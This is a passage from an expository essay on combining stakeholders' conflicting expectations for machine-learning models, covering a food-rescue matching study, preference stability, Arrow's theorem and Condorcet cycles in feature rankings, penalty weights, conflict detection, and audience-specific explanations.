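The study included all three staff members who oversaw the matching, but the other participants had answered an email from the charity. Eight people represented 380 recipient organisations, and one of them worked at an animal shelter. All but one of the participants were white. Volunteering for the charity requires a car and free time, which also limits who can represent volunteers.

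None of the clients who ate the food took part in the study. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead. A pantry employee may know what clients need, but also has an interest in the pantry getting more food.

The final algorithm used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who left early and never checked their learned model against a written rule. Four of the six donor models came from these eight people.

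Lee and colleagues argue that stakeholders can hardly benefit from misrepresenting their priorities, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. That seems too confident for recipients, whose size and neighbourhood don't change between donations. A small pantry could always favour small organisations, although with 380 recipients, moving itself from the middle of its own ranking to the top would raise its score by only about 1.5% of the maximum.

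### The weights as a political decision

Participants gave staff 46% of the votes because staff understood the operation best. That is a good reason to trust staff on factual questions, such as whether volunteers will accept a long drive, but a weaker reason to give them nearly half the say over how to weigh need against convenience, which is a question of values. Staff also choose from the twelve recommendations, so their real influence exceeds 46%.

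Asking the participants to set the weights was more open than letting the researchers do it, but the researchers still decided who counted as a stakeholder and gave each participant an equal say. If clients had been included, the average could have been quite different.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process that makes such decisions more visible. Before the algorithm runs, participants decide together how it should balance individual votes against shared values. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget. A similar receipt could have shown the unhappy volunteer which donations her model had influenced.

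### After the study

The researchers built the tool into the charity's existing software and planned to test it in daily use. Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents only the 2019 results, so it is unclear whether dispatchers ever relied on the tool. According to CMU's *Tech for Good* (2026), the charity's technology did spread through Food Rescue Hero, a platform that grew out of it and was founded by the charity's co-founder, Leah Lizarondo.

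Later research has taken up both the idea and the data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests Borda voting as one way to govern AI systems built from many people's models, but doesn't implement it. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reuses the models of 18 of the food-rescue stakeholders in simulations.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, used the preferences of 19 stakeholders to test how well Borda and four other methods treat minorities. They gave each stakeholder equal weight and generated artificial recipients. Their figures imply that two stakeholders would agree on which of two recipients should come first 66% of the time, on average. With all five methods, the worst-served stakeholder agreed with the collective ranking on nearly 60% of pairs, only modestly more than the 50% expected from a random ranking. The choice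 of method made almost no difference.

But when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-served stakeholder agreed with about 9% of the collective ranking under the Borda rule, which is close to having their preferences reversed. The rule worked tolerably for the food charity partly because its stakeholders wanted similar things. A group with more opposed priorities might not get the same result.

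### When priorities change

A model built from someone's choices also assumes that the person would choose the same way again. Studies of kidney allocation have tested this by repeating questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a study with fewer than 50 participants, found that people changed their answers more often on comparisons they considered difficult.

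Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with 404 members of the public. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, most often when each patient had several advantages.

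The weights participants gave to features changed too. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and grouped participants by how stable their answers and models were. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable changed their weights considerably from one session to the next. Models trained on these people's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than models of the 147 most stable people. In three of four tests, errors also grew as the number of questions between the training data and the predicted choices increased.

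Many of the more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features. They may have been working out what they really thought, or tired and taking shortcuts. A developer should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but can't tell which it was from people's choices alone. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons.

These participants judged imaginary patients in an unfamiliar field, so a dispatcher who matches donations every day may be more consistent. But if someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right only 85% of the time. Some errors by the food study's learned models may therefore reflect inconsistent answers. Lee and colleagues noticed lower accuracy for people who said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

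Random changes partly cancel out when many people vote, but three staff members with 15 votes each are too few for that. In the bread example, if one of them began to put need before travel time and ranked the pantries C, B, A, pantry C would rise to 119.7 points and beat B, which would stay at 119. One staff member's written rule favoured poverty, while her choices favoured travel time. She had to pick between two models that differed in this way, and donations as close as this one would depend on which she picked.

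## What the cases share, and how conflicting expectations can be combined

At the food charity, a vote combined 23 people's conflicting priorities into one recommendation. In most of the other cases there was nothing to combine, because a single researcher or doctor had set the expectation.

| Case | Who set the expectation | Ground | Form | Where it acted | Cost | How conflict was handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
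| Credit scoring | One researcher; lawmakers for age | Mostly belief; a norm for age | Sign of a feature's effect | Model's form | 0.1–2.4% of AUC, depending on the dataset | Not addressed |
| Late payments and criminal records | Researchers | Belief and norm | One feature counts at least as much as another | Model's form and training | Almost no AUC, but some distinctions between short and long delays | Not addressed |
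| Neural-network training | Researchers, experts or annotators | Mostly belief | Target attributions, or inputs marked irrelevant | Training | From better predictions to clearly worse ones | Majority or graded targets |
| EXAGREE | A logistic regression standing in for a person | None | Complete ranking | Choice among trained models | Log loss up to 5% higher | A separate model for each person |
| Pneumonia | Doctors | Belief about how patients were treated | Shape of a feature's curve | Editing after training | Two extra errors in 5,000 for one edit; not reported for asthma | One physician decided |
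| Criminal risk scores | Survey respondents | Norm mixed with belief | Features to leave out | Model's inputs | At least 36 extra errors per 1,000 without age, gender and race | Share of people who approve every feature |
| Food donation | 23 participants in four groups | Mostly values | Weight of each feature | The model itself | No correct answer to measure against | Weighted vote |

The cases measure the loss from meeting an expectation in different ways, so the table can't show which kind of expectation leads to the smallest loss. But it does show that beliefs mostly took the form of signs and curves, while value judgements mostly took the form of exclusions and weights. A developer can test a sign against suitable data, but data can't determine the right weight for poverty. People subject to the decisions rarely had a say, with the food charity's recipient organisations the main exception.

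### A cycle with no majority winner

Suppose three people at the bank rank income, debts and payment history by how much each should count:

- The applicant wants income first, then debts, then payment history.
- The compliance officer wants debts first, then payment history, then income.
- The loan officer wants payment history first, then income, then debts.

Suppose that they have looked at the evidence and still disagree.

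Two of the three put income above debts, two put debts above payment history, and two put payment history above income. Whichever feature the bank puts first, a majority would rank another above it, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

To see how much each ranking reduces accuracy, suppose the bank uses a linear model with standardised, uncorrelated features. The most accurate version has coefficients of size 0.5 for payment history, 0.3 for debts and 0.1 for income. Changing them raises the average squared error by the sum of the squared changes. For example, giving payment history and debts coefficients of size 0.4 makes them equal with the smallest increase in error, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The table counts a tie as satisfying a ranking and gives the Spearman correlation between that ranking and each person's own.

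| Ranking | Applicant | Compliance officer | Loan officer | Average | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, payment history | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Debts, payment history, income | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Payment history, income, debts | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Payment history, debts, income | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, payment history, debts | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
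| Debts, income, payment history | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.08 |

All six rankings have an average of zero because each feature is first for one person, second for another and third for the last, so we can't use the average to choose between them. The Borda rule produces a tie for the same reason, with three points for each feature.

### Keeping only what everyone accepts

Laberge and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all good models agree. If the bank applied the same rule to people, it would have no comparisons left, because at least one person disagrees with the others about each pair of features. If all three people also put the branch where a customer applied at the bottom of their rankings, the bank could at least require the other features to count for more than the branch.

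The bank can start with the unanimous comparisons and still average later. Laberge and colleagues proved that any comparison in their partial order also holds when features are ranked by the average of the models' attributions or ranks. The same is true of people's rankings, since a feature that everyone ranks above another also has a better average rank.

The rule gives everyone a veto, so the number of comparisons it keeps falls quickly as the group grows. If each person's view on a pair were a coin toss, three people would agree on a quarter of pairs, and ten would agree on one in 512. But a veto also preserves dissent that a summary score can hide. In Laberge and colleagues' experiment with two symmetrical features, agreement on each feature's rank scored 0.87 out of 1 on an existing consensus measure, although one of the most accurate networks reversed the features' order.

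The bank might do better to ask for acceptable ranges. If the compliance officer accepts any coefficient for payment history between 0.3 and 0.5, and the loan officer accepts any between 0.4 and 0.7, both accept 0.4 to 0.5. People who want different things can often accept the same model, but a ranking doesn't show this.

### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what any such rule can achieve. It concerns rules that turn several people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions:

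- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule can handle any coherent rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.

With at least three options, no rule can meet all four conditions. This theorem applies to the bank if the features are the options, the stakeholders are the voters, and the bank requires a collective ranking based only on the stakeholders' rankings. But the bank has good reasons to relax some of the conditions.

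It doesn't need an unrestricted domain, because its rule only has to work for the rankings its stakeholders actually hold. Suppose the features fit on a line, perhaps from the applicant's own conduct to their circumstances, so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Majority voting among an odd number of people then never produces a cycle. The middle one of three features on such a line is never anyone's last choice. In the bank's example every feature is someone's last choice, so no such line exists, as Morreau (2025) points out for this pattern in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Real groups may be less divided. In the bail surveys, liberals and conservatives ranked the features in almost the same order.

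Weak Pareto is hard to give up when people are expressing values, but easier when they are expressing beliefs, because they can all be wrong. There may also be no accurate model that can give the ranking they all agree on, a problem that elections don't have.

Non-dictatorship rules out any person whose preferences decide how every pair of options is ranked. A law that fixes the ranking of one pair doesn't violate this condition, but it may override a unanimous preference and so violate weak Pareto.

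The Borda rule violates independence. In the cycle, debts and payment history tie. If the applicant then moves debts above income, debts get four points and payment history gets three, even though nobody has changed how they rank those two. This isn't obviously a fault, because the applicant has shown a stronger preference for debts.

A more worrying problem is that the result depends on how the bank records its features. Suppose the bank splits payment history into long delays and short delays, and everyone ranks the two next to each other with long delays first. The Borda totals become 6 for long delays, 5 for debts, 4 for income and 3 for short delays. The split breaks the tie and puts debts above income, although two of the three people rank income above debts. The bank should therefore agree on what counts as one feature before the vote.

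The bank could also accept an incomplete ranking. Ranking one feature above another only when everyone agrees meets all four conditions but leaves the three features unranked. Or the bank could ask people how much each feature should count, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover, but it would then have to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's.

### When models can't order the features either

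Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result that resembles Arrow's but concerns models instead of people. If two features are correlated and equally accurate models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same when the bank retrains, and put one feature first. Caraker and colleagues looked for a theorem that would cover both results and found only a trivial one. Arrow's rule fails even though it can take every voter into account, whereas a fixed ranking obviously can't match models that disagree.

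They also calculate the average Spearman correlation between a fixed ranking of m interchangeable features and a model's ranking, and give −1/(m − 1). The correct value is 0, because each feature is equally likely to take any rank and the differences cancel out, as they do in the cycle.

Caraker and colleagues give an example that applies to the bank. Income and the ratio of debt to income often have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data, and retraining a model with a different random seed can change which of them ranks higher about half the time. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind. If the compliance officer is arguing with the others about a pair like this, the bank can satisfy either side while giving up almost nothing, but the next retraining may reverse the order. They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and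 reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. That might end the argument, or at least show that neither side has much to gain from it.

### Fixed priorities

The bank could satisfy its requirements in a fixed order. Li and colleagues do this in EXAGREE, which first requires a model's error to be within a tolerance and then looks for the stakeholder's ranking. With a tolerance of 0.03, three of the six rankings in the table remain: the compliance officer's, the loan officer's and the most accurate model's.

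Suppose that a law requires debts to count at least as much as payment history. The law takes priority, so it rules out the loan officer's ranking and the most accurate model's. Only the compliance officer's ranking is left, although the law covers just one of its comparisons. If the law instead required income to count at least as much as payment history, every lawful ranking would add 0.08 to the error. The bank would then have to exceed its tolerance or stop using the model.

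A ranking that puts law first, then accuracy, then preference is easy to defend. It is harder to rank a norm that isn't law, such as the compliance officer's view that a short credit history shouldn't outweigh an applicant's conduct. Beliefs shouldn't be ranked this way, because giving a belief higher priority doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Ranking people instead of requirements is riskier. If the loan officer comes first and has ranked every feature, nobody else has any influence. A strict order would also accept a large loss on a lower priority for a tiny gain on a higher one. Setting a tolerance for loss at each level reduces this problem.

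### Penalty weights as votes

A developer who adds a penalty for each person's expectation also has to choose how much weight each penalty gets. A version of the bank's model with only debts and payment history shows the effect of these weights. Let d be the coefficient of payment history minus the coefficient of debts. The most accurate model has d = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Changing d from this value adds the least error if the two coefficients move in opposite directions, each by half the change. The error then increases by half the square of the change.

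Suppose that the applicant and the compliance officer want debts to lead by 0.2, so d = −0.2, while the loan officer wants payment history to lead by 0.4. With squared penalties, training minimises

½(d − 0.2)² + λ₁(d + 0.2)² + λ₂(d + 0.2)² + λ₃(d − 0.4)².

Setting the slope to zero gives

d = [½ × 0.2 + λ₁ × (−0.2) + λ₂ × (−0.2) + λ₃ × 0.4] / (½ + λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃).

This is a weighted average of what each party wants, in which each person's preference has weight λ and the data have weight one half. Penalties on absolute differences, such as λ₃|d − 0.4|, also use weights, but combine them more like votes in an election, where the side with more total weight wins.

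| Weights for applicant, compliance officer, loan officer | Lead with squared penalties | Lead with absolute penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, absolute penalties give the majority exactly what it wants. If the loan officer's expectation counts twice, the two sides cancel out and the data determine the result. If it counts three times, the result is what she wants.

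Squared penalties always produce a compromise, but a person can shift it in their favor by exaggerating. With equal weights, payment history keeps a slight lead even though two of the three people want debts to lead, because the loan officer's target is further from the middle. If she asked for a lead of 1.0 instead of 0.4, the result would rise from 0.03 to 0.20. With absolute penalties, the same exaggeration would change nothing.

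The overall size of the weights also matters, since multiplying all three by ten reduces the data's share of the vote from 1/7 to 1/61. Equal weights don't give equal votes if the penalties use different units, for instance if one measures coefficients and another changes in the probability of default. Participants at the food charity discussed how many votes each group should have, while a developer who tunes λ until the model performs well makes the same kind of decision, usually without anyone noticing.

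### Protecting the worst-off person

Another rule, meant to protect the worst-off person, is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. In the cycle, this rules out the three rankings that leave someone at −1. The other three leave the worst-off person at −0.5, and each is one person's own ranking. The rule therefore gives one person exactly the ranking they asked for, but it doesn't determine which person. Allowing two features to tie doesn't help, because every such ranking leaves someone at about −0.87.

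The tolerance of 0.03 rules out the applicant's own ranking. The most accurate model's ranking gives the two officers 0.5 each and the applicant −1. Switching to the loan officer's ranking raises the applicant to −0.5 but lowers the compliance officer from 0.5 to −0.5. The rule favours this switch, although the applicant gains less than the compliance officer loses.

Protecting whoever scores lowest can also give too much influence to someone whose expectation no good model can meet, since that person will often be the worst-off. The bank can correct for this by measuring how far each person falls below the best score available to them. Within the tolerance, that best score is −0.5 for the applicant and 1 for each officer. The most accurate model's ranking leaves all three people 0.5 below their best, while either officer's own ranking leaves the other officer 1.5 below. By this measure,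 the bank should keep the model it already has. Both versions of the rule protect whoever does worst, but they lead to opposite choices because they use different baselines.

### Expectations that conflict only in combination

The compliance officer wants debts to count at least as much as payment history, which adds 0.02 to the error. The loan officer wants income to count at least as much as debts, which also adds 0.02. Each increase alone is within the tolerance of 0.03, but meeting both requirements exceeds it. The first requirement pushes the coefficient for debts up towards that for payment history, while the second pushes it down towards that for income. Of the models that meet both requirements, the one with the smallest error has all three coefficients at 0.3, which adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

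A bank that tests each expectation separately would therefore conclude that it can meet both. With a longer list, it needs to find out which requirements are responsible for the conflict. Suppose the list is:

1. Debts count at least as much as payment history.
2. Income counts at least as much as debts.
3. Payment history counts at least as much as income.
4. A worse payment history never lowers the estimated risk.

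No model within the tolerance meets all four requirements. The developer removes them one at a time and checks whether the rest can be met. If they can, the removed requirement is part of the conflict, so the developer puts it back. If they can't, it stays out.

Without requirement 1, the others add only 0.02, so it goes back, and the same is true of requirement 2. Without requirement 3, the others still add 0.08, so it stays out, as does requirement 4. Requirements 1 and 2 remain, and dropping either would resolve the conflict.

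The procedure needs only one check per requirement. Every requirement that remains is necessary to the conflict, but a list can contain several conflicts, and the order of removal determines which one the developer finds. To find the smallest, the developer can test each requirement alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, stopping at the first conflict. For ten requirements, that means checking 10 single requirements and 45 pairs before any larger group.

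In a linear model like this one, each check is a quick, exact calculation. With neural networks, a search can miss a suitable model, so the developer can report only a suspected conflict.

Knowing which two requirements conflict lets the two officers discuss which one to relax, without the applicant having to give up anything unrelated. The bank could also raise its tolerance to 0.08 or try a different kind of model. Some conflicts result from the model's form, as when a simple additive model could satisfy a strong ordering only by ignoring the lower-ranked feature.

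### A separate model for each person

EXAGREE avoids combining expectations by finding a model for each stakeholder, but a bank has to give each applicant one decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes ways to reconcile such models. One method finds pairs of models that disagree about cases similar to the one being decided, then adjusts the conflicting predictions. A developer can then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions. In the paper's experiments, disagreement fell and accuracy remained competitive.

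This would help if the loan officer's model refused an applicant whom the compliance officer's model accepted. It wouldn't settle which feature should count more, because models that make the same decision on every applicant can still rank the features differently, as the comparisons in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* showed.

### One model with several accounts

Some conflicts concern what people need to be told, and the bank can resolve those without changing the model. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) lists what different recipients need from an explanation of an automated business process. A loan customer needs a simple account of the outcome, an employee who verifies loans needs to know what to do next and why, and a compliance officer needs records that show which rules the system applied.

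Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system that explains predictions to patients, clinicians and data scientists. For each prediction, a fixed record holds the model's output, the SHAP attributions, and limits on the claims allowed in the explanation. One language model plans the explanation, another writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can request up to two revisions. In one case, the check caught an error in a draft for a stroke patient, which listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction although both had lowered the estimate.

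The accounts for clinicians and data scientists kept the features in almost exactly the order of their attributions. The accounts for patients moved features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up by 0.62 places on average, and moved features such as age down by 0.31. Musicco and colleagues consider this reordering a legitimate adaptation. It can be, but a reader may assume that the first feature mentioned counted most. Separate headings for what counted most and what the reader can change would prevent this misunderstanding.

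Musicco and colleagues had a language model read the finished accounts and infer whether each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Its answers matched the recorded directions 100% of the time for accounts written for clinicians and data scientists, but only 70% of the time for those written for patients. Accounts produced by a single prompt asking for text suitable for patients scored 99%. Vague wording may explain much of the gap, but an explanation is missing something basic if patients can't tell whether their weight raised or lowered the estimate.

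Only 15 people, five for each audience, rated the accounts. The lay readers who stood in for patients gave them 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.0 for increasing trust, while the clinicians gave them 4.7 and 4.1.

A shared record at least makes it possible to check the accounts against each other. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) recommends deriving all explanations from one such record, because explanations produced independently may describe the same model in incompatible ways. Misleading attributions can still make the record misleading. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that an explanation alone can't show whether the model meets the assumptions behind it, and proposes adding information about robustness and validity, along with instructions for interpreting the result. The bank would need to include this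 information in both the applicant's letter and the compliance officer's file.

If the bank keeps its most accurate model, the applicant's letter could begin with income, since he asked about it, and say that income counted least. The compliance officer could see the full ranking of factors. Both accounts would be true, but she wanted debts to outweigh payment history, and that would require a different model.

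An explanation that looks right may hide a problem in the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found in *How do I fool you?* that experts trusted a model far more when its explanation showed only features they approved of. A stakeholder's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model meets the stakeholder's expectation. A constraint should apply to the model as well as its explanation, and the bank should check it on the model itself.
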